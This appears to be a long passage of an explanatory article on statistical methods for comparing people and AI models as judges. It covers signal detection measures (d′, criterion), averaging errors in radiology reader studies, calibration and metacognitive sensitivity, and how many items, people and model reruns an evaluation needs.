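They first collected answers by people and by GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about short social stories, keeping only correct answers so that mistakes would not reveal who wrote them. A judge then read a story and two answers, one by a person and one by AI. Half the judges had to pick the AI answer, and the other half had to pick the human one. Each person judged one pair, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged pairs containing its own answers.

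| Judge | AI texts from | d′ when asked for the AI text | d′ when asked for the human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People were better judges than GPT-4, but GPT-5 was much better than people. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the model's answers became harder for people to recognize, and the model became a better judge.

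#### What the two questions reveal about GPT-4

GPT-4's results depended on the question. It did better than chance when asked to find the AI text, but when asked to find the human text, it picked the AI text more often than not.

The reason seems to be length. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, and as a judge it tended to pick the longer answer whichever kind of text it was asked to find. This raised its accuracy when it was asked for the AI text and lowered it when it was asked for the human text. If Zhao and colleagues had asked only for the AI text, they would have credited GPT-4 with a moderate ability to recognize AI writing.

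We can roughly separate ability from this preference by assuming that the preference adds as much to d′ in one task as it takes away in the other. The average of the two d′ values then measures ability, and half their difference measures the preference for the AI text. GPT-4 has an ability of −0.16, or practically none, and a preference of 0.95. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.05 and a preference of 0.04. People had an ability of 1.23 and a preference of 0.13 with GPT-4's texts, and an ability of 0.52 and a preference of 0.25 with GPT-5's.

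The criterion c that Zhao and colleagues report measures a leaning towards the first or second position on the page, so it does not capture the preference for long answers. GPT-4 also leaned towards the first position, with a c of −0.72 when it was looking for AI text, which means that it picked the first answer roughly three times in four. People had no consistent preference for either position, and neither did GPT-5 when looking for AI text. Showing each pair in both orders kept the position preference from being confused with ability, but only the second question revealed the preference for long answers.

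#### How to read these d′ values

Zhao and colleagues treated "the target is first" as the signal and used the ordinary d′ formula without dividing by √2, so their values are not on the single-item scale. This does not affect comparisons within the study, because everyone judged pairs. For comparison with a study that shows one text at a time, dividing by √2 changes GPT-5's d′ from 2.09 to 1.48 and the human d′ from 0.77 to 0.54.

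The method also limits how high d′ can go. Zhao and colleagues calculated it separately for each pair of texts and each question, using eight judgments, four with the target first and four with it second. With so few judgments, the usual half-case correction has a large effect. Eight correct answers give a d′ of only 2.56, and a single mistake reduces it to 1.81. GPT-5's average of 2.09 is close to the maximum, so its true lead over people may be larger than the table shows.

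Each participant answered only once, so the human values come from pooled answers. If people favoured different positions, pooling lowered the human d′ and exaggerated the gap between humans and GPT-5.

#### Which people, and which clues

Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 12 features of the texts, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It identified the writer with 98% accuracy for pairs with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% for pairs with GPT-5's. The texts therefore contained enough clues to identify the writer, even in the GPT-5 pairs that people found difficult. People made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which distinguished the two kinds of answer, and still gave weight to length, which was no longer a useful clue.

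People who often used chatbots were better at identifying GPT-5's texts, but not at identifying the human ones. A human baseline for this task may therefore become outdated as models change and people get used to them, and frequent chatbot users would give a different baseline from people who rarely use AI.

People can also lean heavily towards one answer when they see texts one at a time. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025), people in Japan rated texts on a seven-point scale from AI to human. They correctly identified up to 56.8% of the AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them, but only 31.5% of the human ones. The other ratings of human texts were on the AI side or at the midpoint. A study that used only AI texts would not have shown this doubt about human writing.

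### Checking for a bias towards "yes"

The faux pas study dealt with bias by adding stories where the right answer was different. Research on introspection shows that control questions need to be very similar to the main question.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied whether models can notice a change to their own internal activity. They added a pattern associated with a concept, such as bread, to the activity of two large open-weight models, then asked each model whether it detected an "injected thought". With the injection at the most favourable point in the network, Qwen3-235B answered yes in 54% of its coherent answers. Without an injection, neither model ever answered yes.

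Adding a pattern to a model's activity might make it more inclined to say yes to any question. Trials without an injection can't test for this, so the apparent hit rate of 54% and false-alarm rate of zero don't rule it out. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the injection and asked questions whose correct answer was no.

Simple questions with obvious answers revealed little bias, but questions worded more like the main one revealed a lot. With one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. When the injection was at certain other points in the network, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself.

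Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models can detect injections, because in the most favourable parts of the network the "yes" rate was higher for the main question than for any of the controls. But the effect is much smaller when measured against 29% rather than zero. The flagging team faces a similar risk. If its harmless replies are all about recipes and train times, a model that flags anything mentioning violence will raise almost no false alarms in the test. The team should include harmless replies that resemble the harmful ones, such as a summary of a crime novel, and give the same replies to its human reviewers.

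### Whether bias is part of performance

A good argument against separating bias from ability is that users experience a model's answers, which depend as much on its criterion as on its discriminability. A false accusation of lying is no less harmful to the accused when the judge has a respectable d′. Similarly, GPT-4's refusal to say what Lisa knew would have been just as unhelpful in a real conversation, even though it answered correctly when the question was worded differently.

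Leaning towards one answer can also be useful. Markowitz, quoted by Higley, says that truth bias is thought to have evolved because constantly doubting everyone would take a lot of effort and strain relationships. If most statements are true, a judge who tends to believe people will usually be right, but this tendency doesn't improve accuracy in experiments where half the statements are lies.

A test with equal numbers of lies and truths can hide a difference between people and a model that matters a great deal in use. Suppose a group of people catch 40% of lies and wrongly label 36% of honest statements as lies, which is about the middle of the range in Markowitz and Hancock's experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 85.8% of lies but wrongly labelled 80.5% of honest statements as lies. The two sets of rates come from different messages, so this comparison is only an illustration. With equal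 numbers of lies and truths, the people are right 52% of the time and the model 53%. If only 10% of statements are lies, the people are right 62% of the time and the model 26%.

If 10% of the statements were lies, the people's errors would also do less harm than the model's, unless a missed lie was at least roughly nine times as bad as a false accusation.

Bias is still different from a lack of ability, and it can be much easier to change. GPT-3.5 went from calling 99% of messages true to calling 67% true when given one more piece of information, and on the hotel reviews, models moved from extreme caution to near neutrality with a new prompt. No similar change of prompt enabled the models to tell honest students from cheats.

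A bias measured in one test may also be absent in the next. Gemini 1.5 Flash classified most people who talked about their friends as truthful, but most people in interviews about cheating as lying. Dong and colleagues similarly found that a model's criterion on one benchmark usually predicts its criterion on another poorly. An evaluator who treats bias as a fixed part of a model's performance may therefore wrongly predict how the model will behave in a product.

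Changing a model's criterion may not be enough if people make the final decision, because they also lean towards certain answers. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a study in which people trusted an AI lie detector less the more certain it was of an accusation, which made the system less accurate in use. A company that plans to leave the final decision to people needs to test the model and its users together.

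Adjusting the criterion also cannot make a judge with very little discriminability useful as a lie detector. For a judge with a d′ of 0.2, when 10% of statements are lies and both errors are equally bad, the best c is about 11, which is so strict that the judge would never accuse anyone.

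## Reader studies and confidence research: graded scores against yes-or-no decisions

People differ in their criteria, just as models do, and this can distort a comparison when researchers combine several people's answers into one human score. The problem is familiar from medical reader studies, in which several clinicians and a model judge the same cases. The model usually gives each case a score, so researchers can draw its ROC curve. Each clinician usually answers yes or no, which gives only one point on the plot. Researchers often average these points and conclude that the model is better if the "average clinician" falls below its curve.

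### How averaging lowers the human score

Suppose two radiologists each have a d′ of 1.5. One is cautious about reporting disease, with a c of .75, and the other reports it readily, with a c of −.75.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious radiologist | 50.0% | 6.7% | 1.50 |
| Ready radiologist | 93.3% | 50.0% | 1.50 |
| Average of their rates | 71.7% | 28.3% | 1.15 |
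| Model with a d′ of 1.2 | 73.5% | 28.3% | 1.20 |

The model in the last row is worse than either radiologist, yet its curve passes above their average.

This happens because an ROC curve bulges upwards. The average of two points on the curve lies on the straight line between them, which runs below the curve. The loss depends on how far apart the criteria are. If the radiologists had criteria of .25 and −.25, their averaged rates would give a d′ of 1.45, and the error would hardly matter. Nobody averages points on the model's curve, so the model's score has no similar loss.

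Averaged rates are a fair baseline for deciding whether to replace how a hospital currently reads scans, but a poor measure of the radiologists' ability. If the hospital sends each scan to whichever of the two radiologists is free, it will catch 71.7% of the disease and wrongly flag 28.3% of the healthy patients. A model with a d′ of 1.2 and a fixed cut-off would do slightly better, because it applies the same standard to every scan. But the averaged rates don't show that the hospital would improve more if both radiologists adopted a neutral criterion. They would then catch 77.3% of the disease and wrongly flag 22.7% of the healthy patients, which the model could not match at any cut-off.

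Drawing the model's whole curve can also make the model look better than it is. A hospital has to choose one cut-off before it uses a model, but someone reading the chart can compare each clinician with the model at a different cut-off. In a well-known paper on skin cancer, Esteva and colleagues stated that the model outperformed any dermatologist whose point fell below its curve. This may be true of each dermatologist separately, but there may be no single cut-off at which the model beats them all.

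### Re-analyses with summary ROC curves

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI used simple averages. They recommend summary ROC curves, which medical statisticians developed to combine several studies of one diagnostic test. In this use, each point represents a clinician rather than a study, and the software fits a curve through the points instead of averaging them. The method needs only each clinician's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

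The fit relies on an assumption about the curve's shape. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used a model whose curves have the form

H = F^θ

where a smaller θ means better discrimination. The area under such a curve is 1/(1 + θ). The cautious radiologist's rates give a θ of .256 and the ready one's give .100. Averaging these gives .178 and an area of .85, close to the true .86. The averaged rates would give only .79. The real method also weights clinicians by how many cases they read, and its random-effects version allows for differences between clinicians beyond their choice of criterion.

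Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied the method to several widely cited studies of older AI systems. Three of the comparisons gave these areas, with 95% intervals where available.

| Task | Model's AUC | Clinicians' summary AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 22 dermatologists | .94 | .97 (.96 to .98) |
| Any abnormality on knee MRI | .937 (.895 to .980) | .953 (.937 to .969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays, 4 radiologists | .77 | .73 (.66 to .83) |

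The skin cancer result changed most. The average dermatologist had fallen below the model's curve, but only four of the 22 dermatologists performed worse than this supposed average. With a summary curve instead, the dermatologists outperformed the model.

In the chest X-ray study, averaging did little harm because the averaged point lay close to the summary curve. The original paper reported that the model was significantly better than the average radiologist, but that result was uncertain because the study had only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia. The interval for the radiologists easily includes the model's score.

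These re-analyses are good evidence that the averaging fault affected prominent papers, but weaker evidence about whether the AI or the clinicians performed better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most clinicians' rates off published charts by eye. The area under the curve also covers false-alarm rates at which few clinicians may have worked, and the curve's shape there depends on the assumed formula. For a particular use, comparing hit rates within the range where clinicians worked requires less guesswork.

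### Asking clinicians for ratings

Researchers can avoid fitting a curve across clinicians by asking each one for a graded rating. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for doing this in radiology: people can distinguish levels of likelihood, and their decision thresholds vary from person to person, with how common the disease is, and with how serious they think each type of error is.

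Graded ratings let researchers draw an ROC curve for each clinician. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, for example, eight radiologists rated their suspicion of cancer from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the area under each radiologist's curve before averaging, so differences in how the radiologists used the scale could not lower the average. They were comparing ways of producing the images, but the same procedure works for comparing radiologists with a model.

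Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that graded scores can be unnatural. Radiologists report that a lung nodule is present or absent, yet some studies have asked them to score nodules on a 100-point scale. Their scores may partly reflect how well they handle an unfamiliar scale, and the result may not apply in the clinic.

This objection is weaker where clinicians already use a scale, as radiologists do when they assign mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) used these categories to compare three radiologists with AI models. The radiologists filled in an electronic form that matched the output required of the models, and both groups received the same short guide to the categories. The researchers counted categories 4 and 5 as candidates for biopsy, so an ordinary report supplied both a grade and a decision.

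Another solution is to collect a rating and a separate decision for every case. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* notes that 2022 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration endorses this approach. The study compares readers with and without AI help. With it, the readers' area under the ROC curve rose modestly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly.

Those two results are compatible. Suppose a reader recalls every patient whose suspicion score is above 50. If AI help raises the score for a cancer from 60 to 80, the cancer now ranks above a benign lump scored 70, so the area under the ROC curve increases. But the reader would have recalled the patient anyway. Researchers who collected only ratings might therefore overestimate the benefit to patients.

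### Whether practice has changed

Recent reviews suggest practice is still uneven. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) found 21 studies, 15 of which tested AI working alone against people or an expert standard. Some studies reported AUC, others sensitivity, accuracy or kappa (a measure of agreement). Few gave the four counts needed to work out the other measures, and the studies were too different to combine.

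In one study from the review, Lee and colleagues tested a model on 10,285 chest X-rays, ten of which showed lung cancer. The model caught 90% of the cancers and radiologists caught 60%, but the model's false-alarm rate was 3.1%, about ten times the radiologists' 0.3%. These rates give a d′ of 3.15 for the model and 3.00 for the radiologists, and a c of 0.29 and 1.25 respectively. Most of the gap in cancers caught could therefore come from a difference in criterion, although ten cancers are too few to settle the question.

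In a fracture study by Pastor and colleagues, a radiologist had a hit rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, compared with 82% and 31% for the AI. The radiologist did better on both, so a difference in criterion cannot explain the gap.

Even a lead in both sensitivity and specificity can be misleading when the human figures are averages. *Artificial intelligence versus radiologists in predicting lung cancer treatment response* pooled the two measures separately and reports that AI was ahead by 6 percentage points in sensitivity and 4 in specificity. In the example of the two radiologists, averaging alone lowers each measure by 5.6 points compared with a neutral reader of the same ability. The radiologists in that review may have had more similar criteria than the two in the example, but the pooled figures do not rule out averaging as the explanation for AI's lead.

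A review that uses a summary curve can still average over readers who applied different criteria. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of clinicians working with and without AI, and combined 23 of them with a summary curve. Only one of the 23 stated its threshold. Where a study gave no overall figure for its readers, the review used the mean of their individual figures, so the curve corrected for different criteria between studies but not always within them.

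There is also a dispute about whether reviewers should pool AI results. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (2026) argues that there is no "true AUC" to estimate when each study tests a different model, and that pooling makes sense mainly when the same model is tested on several samples. This is a strong objection to a single figure for "AI", but a weaker one to a summary curve for radiologists who all read the same cases, because that curve describes a particular group doing a particular task.

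Better reporting would let other researchers correct many of these problems. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection, found that none of its included studies published each reader's result on each case. Even a table of each reader's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would be enough to draw a summary curve.

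### Four quantities that reports mix up

Graded scores cause a different kind of confusion when they express how sure a judge is of being right. Besides mean confidence, accuracy and calibration, researchers can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

In *Unmasking Illusions*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) asked 110 people to judge whether each of 40 videos was a deepfake (a video faked or altered with AI), and then to judge the same videos again. Half of the videos were fake. Mean confidence was 77.6% and accuracy was 65.6%, so participants were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average.

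The weakest of five AI detectors was right on 87.5% of the same videos, 22 percentage points more than people. Mistaking people's confidence for their accuracy would shrink the apparent gap to 10 points.

The study cannot show how well participants' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because they gave only one confidence rating, after all 80 judgments. A participant who was sure about the obvious fakes and unsure about the rest could give the same rating as one whose confidence was unrelated to being right. Someone who reports 78% confidence also may not expect to get 78% of the answers right.

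In their yes-or-no answers, participants said "real" 59% of the time. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they caught 57% of the fakes and wrongly doubted 25% of the real videos, which gives a d′ of 0.83 and a c of 0.25. These rates are averages over 110 people who probably had different criteria, so a typical participant's d′ was probably somewhat higher.

The four quantities can come apart completely. Each judge in this invented example is right on 70% of the items.

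| What the judge does | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 70% | 0 | .50 |
| Says 90% on half the items and 50% on the rest, and is right on 70% of each half | 70% | 20 points | .50 |
| Says 90% on half and is right on 90% of them, and says 50% on the rest and is right on 50% | 70% | 0 | .74 |
| Says 100% when right and 99% when wrong | 99.7% | 29.7 points | 1.00 |

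Calibration error here means expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, averaged over all answers. Sorting is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

The first three judges have the same accuracy and mean confidence, but only the third helps a user decide which answers to check. The last judge comes from an example in *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a user who took the percentages at face value would never check anything.

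Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often repair a model's calibration afterwards by converting its confidence scores to more realistic ones. If answers marked 99% are usually wrong, software can display a lower number. Sorting right answers from wrong ones is harder to improve, because a conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the sorting unchanged.

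Their mathematical model also shows why sorting matters when people use AI advice. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and accepts the AI's answer only when it is more likely to be right than their own. The person would reach 76% accuracy with an AI that is right 75% of the time and has a sorting score of .60, but 81% with an AI that is right 70% of the time and has a sorting score of .85. These figures assume that the person uses the confidence scores perfectly and that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. Li and Steyvers then asked 110 people to find the most common colour among moving dots, and confirmed that advice with better-sorted confidence led to better decisions.

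### Separating sorting from ability

Judges who are better at a task also find it easier to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If a judge's confidence reflects all the evidence behind each answer and the judge's criterion is neutral, the sorting score is about .66 at a d′ of 1 and about .90 at a d′ of 3. A model may therefore sort its answers better than people do because it assesses its own uncertainty better, or only because it is better at the task. The same doubt applies to the sorting scores Hou and colleagues reported, .71 for people and .57 for models.

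Meta-d′ is meant to solve this problem. It is the d′ that a judge making perfect use of the evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Software estimates it by finding the value that makes the ratings given to right and wrong answers most likely. Dividing meta-d′ by the judge's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A judge with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of .75, which means that confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind the answers.

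Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about .65 to .90, so the models' confidence was informative but always fell short of the ideal value of 1.

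On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, which would have given it a large advantage on a raw sorting score. Its M-ratio, which corrects for d′, was also higher, but the difference was too uncertain to count as meaningful in practice. Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels on this task, which looks like poor calibration but does not necessarily mean poor sorting.

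No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether these models judge their own answers better than people do. Repeating it with people would also be hard, because Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate. Statistical methods that combine data from many participants can work with fewer answers per person.

Meta-d′ also depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory, and Cacioli's tests of smaller models contradicted one of them, equal spreads. Recent research has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is independent of d′ and of a general tendency to give high ratings. The ratio can exceed 1 if a judge gains information between answering and rating, so people and models should give their ratings at the same stage.

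In a second set of experiments, the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and its c moved beyond 0.6 in either direction. The small models in Cacioli's study responded much less clearly when asked to be cautious. An evaluator who cannot get graded scores from a commercial model might therefore use such warnings to collect several points on its ROC curve. But the warnings sometimes changed d′ too, by as much as 41%, so the points would not always belong to one curve.

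### Letting people and models choose when to answer

A person's confidence rating of "4 out of 5" may not mean the same as a model's. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring a decision that depends on confidence. It used 243 trivia questions whose clues get steadily easier, and players interrupt with a buzzer when they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong interruption can lose five, so players benefit from judging accurately how sure they are before they answer.

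Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct) played 93 live matches, 55 of them between people and models. The two GPT models gave many more wrong answers than the human teams, especially early in a question. At most points in a question, they were more likely to have the right answer than all but the best quarter of players, but most human teams had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes.

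Sung and colleagues had the software buzz whenever the probability of the model's words exceeded a threshold, which differs somewhat from how people decide when to buzz. They had set the threshold using human games on older, easier questions, so it may have been too low for the new ones. Some of the models' apparent overconfidence could therefore come from the researchers' choice of threshold.

Another test helps separate the two explanations. Fifteen players worked through 35 to 40 questions, guessing after each clue and saying whether they would buzz. On most questions, people were more than 50% likely to buzz when their guess was right, while the models stayed below 45%. People were also usually less likely than the models to buzz when their guess was wrong. Changing a model's buzzing threshold would raise or lower both of its rates together, so it could not close both gaps. On these questions,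 people's confidence distinguished right guesses from wrong ones better than the models' confidence did.

But the choice of questions may have contributed to this. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence as they worked, and their instructions encouraged them to write clues that made it confidently wrong. They also made sure people could answer the finished questions. The results show that models can have this weakness, but not how large it would be on questions chosen without looking at a model's mistakes.

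Sung and colleagues also propose a calibration score, CalScore, that can reward worse calibration. Before adjusting for how early people answer, it averages the model's confidence, counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores .28. If it always reported 100%, it would score .40 despite being worse calibrated. When a model is wrong more than half the time, as even the best models were until nearly all the clues were out, lower confidence raises the score instead. Evaluators interested only in calibration should use the expected calibration error, which the paper also gives.

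### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Sung and colleagues collected both stated confidence and token probabilities (the probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer) for the same questions. The two measures had these calibration errors, where 0 is perfect.

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .224 | .353 |
| GPT-4 | .259 | .388 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | .392 | .339 |
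| Llama-3.1-8B | .693 | .397 |

GPT-4 was much better calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B when measured by stated confidence, but slightly worse when measured by token probability. A paper that reports "the model's calibration" without naming the measure could therefore support either ranking.

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single fixed word such as "harmful". With longer answers, a model with high confidence in a fact may still split its probability among several ways of phrasing it. GRACE answers are typically three or four words long, and the researchers averaged the words' probabilities. Paragraph-length answers would have been harder to handle. Token probabilities can also be evidence about something other than confidence. For example, Hu and colleagues used them to compare sentences in grammar tests.

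Stated confidence is closer to how people rate their own answers, and it is what a user sees. It also depends more on how the question is asked. Servajean and Servajean cite evidence that changing the number of points on the confidence scale affects how efficiently a model uses it.

Researchers sometimes measure confidence differently in humans and models. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked journal editors and junior researchers to guess how prestigious a journal had published each research idea, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For the models they had trained on this task, they took confidence from token probabilities. These measures can be used to check whether each side was more confident when right, but not to compare how well calibrated the two sides were, because a rating of 4 does not correspond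 to any particular percentage.

### Which measures may be compared

The two sides of a comparison need the same kind of measure, taken on the same items.

| Measure for people | Measure for the model | What the pair can show |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yes-or-no answers | Yes-or-no answers at a cut-off fixed in advance | Errors and their cost, and d′ if its assumptions hold |
| Summary curve, or the average of individual curves | ROC curve | Ability to tell signal from noise |
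| Averaged hit and false-alarm rates | Hit and false-alarm rates at one cut-off | The effect of replacing the whole group |
| Averaged hit and false-alarm rates | ROC curve | Nothing reliable about ability |
| A percentage for each answer | A stated percentage for each answer | Calibration |
| A rating for each answer, on any scale | A stated rating or token probability for each answer | Sorting, if accuracy is similar or the analysis allows for it |
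| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Nothing about who is better |

Li and Steyvers also warn that the AUC for sorting right answers from wrong ones differs from the usual AUC for sorting signal items from noise items. A judge with a d′ of 1 who uses the evidence perfectly scores .66 on the first and .76 on the second. A table that compared a model's .76 on the second with a person's .66 on the first could therefore show a gap between two equally good judges.

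The flagging team could collect most of these measures in one test. Its reviewers and the model would each answer "harmful" or "harmless" for every reply, then give the chance, from 50% to 100%, that the answer was right. The answers would provide hit and false-alarm rates for each reviewer, and the percentages would show calibration and sorting. Combining the two into a single scale, from "harmless, 100% sure" to "harmful, 100% sure", would also give an ROC curve. If the team also recorded the model's token probabilities, it should report them separately, since the reviewers have no equivalent.

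## Statistics: how many people, items and trials are enough

The d′ that evaluators calculate from a test is an estimate. Another set of replies of the same kind would give a somewhat different value, even if the judge had not changed. A standard approximation gives the variance of the estimate:

Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H)/[Nₛ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[Nₙ × φ(z(F))²]

Nₛ and Nₙ are the numbers of signal and noise items, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

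For the neutral judge from the theory section, H is .773 and F is .227. These rates correspond to points .75 standard deviations above and below the centre of the normal curve. The curve's height at both points is .301, so each half of the formula is about 1.93 divided by the number of items.

| Signal items and noise items (each) | Standard error of d′ | 95% interval around 1.5 | Smallest difference two independent judges can reliably show |
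|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .44 | 0.64 to 2.36 | 1.74 |
| 50 | .28 | 0.96 to 2.04 | 1.10 |
| 200 | .14 | 1.23 to 1.77 | 0.55 |
| 670 | .08 | 1.35 to 1.65 | 0.30 |

"Reliably" here means with 80% power, so a real difference will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in four out of five such tests. A difference of 0.3 is not trivial, since a neutral judge with a d′ of 1.5 catches 77% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 23% of harmless ones, while one with a d′ of 1.2 catches 73% and wrongly flags 27%. To detect that gap reliably, evaluators need roughly 670 harmful and 670 harmless replies per judge.

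An extreme criterion makes d′ harder to measure. The cautious judge, who has the same d′ but a false-alarm rate of only 6.7%, needs about 37% more items for the same precision. Unequal numbers of signal and noise items also reduce precision. With the flagging team's 50 harmful and 150 harmless replies, the model's d′ of 1.68 has a standard error of .23. With 100 of each, the standard error would be .20. If the team kept only 50 harmful replies, it could not get the standard error below .20 however many harmless ones it added.

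Jeff Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, checked the approximate formula for the standard error of d′ against exact calculations. The usual 95% intervals were quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind, but less accurate with fewer. For a true d′ of 1.5 and 16 trials of each kind, the exact standard error is 0.54 and the formula gives 0.49.

Small samples also shift the average estimate by an amount that depends on the number of trials. In one simulation, everyone had a true d′ of 2.56, but half the people judged 20 items of each kind and the other half judged 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should produce 2.5%. A team that gives a model hundreds of items and each person a few dozen may have the same problem.

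### Testing both judges on the same items

The figure of 670 assumes that each judge gets a separate set of items. Evaluators can use fewer if both judges see the same items, which is called a paired comparison even when the items appear one at a time. An unusually difficult set of replies then lowers both scores, so the difference between them changes less.

According to Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two judges' scores, divided by the number of items. If the scores vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the variance falls to (1 − ρ) times its unpaired value. A correlation of .5 halves it, although the reduction in the guide's worked example is a third. The same factor applies to a difference in d′ if the judges' answers correlate at ρ within each kind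 of item. With a correlation of .5, the team would need about 680 replies in total (340 harmful and 340 harmless), compared with about 2,700 if each judge had a separate set.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the smallest significant difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that each solve about half the problems, it is 11 percentage points with an unpaired test and 8 with a paired test. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

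Comparisons between a model and people will probably gain less. Wang suspects language models produce such regular results because they learn from similar data by similar methods, and people do not share that training. Even two people may not find the same items difficult. In Alvarez and Konkle's *Decision-margin consistency*, 45 people sorted 160 pictures reduced to outlines into 16 categories, and the correlation between two people's right and wrong answers was only .33. With that correlation, the 670 items of each kind would fall to about 450.

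### People, items and repeated runs

Evaluators can collect more data by recruiting more people, writing more items or running the model again. These are not interchangeable, because each reduces a different kind of uncertainty. If every person judges every item, the variance of the gap between the model's accuracy and the people's average is roughly

σ²(people)/P + σ²(items)/I + σ²(slips)/(P × I) + σ²(runs)/(I × K)

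where P is the number of people, I the number of items and K the number of times the model judges each item. The first term reflects differences in ability between people. In the second, σ(items) is how much the gap between the model and people varies from item to item. The last two cover people's passing slips and the model's changes of answer.

Suppose these four standard deviations are 5, 30, 35 and 30 percentage points.

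| People | Runs per item | Items | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 20 | 9.9 points |
| 12 | 10 | 20 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 7.1 points |
| 12 | 1 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 12 | 10 | 200 | 2.7 points |

With 20 items, the standard error cannot fall below 6.7 points, however many people and runs the team adds. If the true gap were 10 points, a test with unlimited people and runs would detect it only about a third of the time. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes the same point about psychology experiments, where power typically stays below 100% even as the number of participants goes to infinity.

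**Reruns add no items.** Suppose a model answers 20 questions 100 times each, never changes its answer to any question, and gets 80% of them right. An analyst who treats these as 2,000 independent trials will report a standard error of 0.9 points. The true standard error is 8.9 points, because the data cover only 20 questions.

Rerunning a model on the same questions makes its score more precise when its answers vary, but only up to a limit. In Evan Miller's example, questions are spread evenly from those the model never gets right to those it always does. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, since the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

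Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for averaging over repeated runs. In this example, it makes the model always right on the questions it used to get right more than half the time and always wrong on the rest. The variance is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, but more runs can't reduce it.

Some evaluators care only about a particular set of questions, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a model's performance on a fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The flagging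 team wants to know about next month's replies, so it needs generalized accuracy, with its larger standard error.

The best use of a budget depends on what makes scores vary. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables of data, each model was fairly consistent when it repeated a question, but scores differed a lot between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, models were less consistent when they repeated a question, but scores differed less between questions. Rerunning questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the fallacy set, and adding new questions would reduce it more for the table set.

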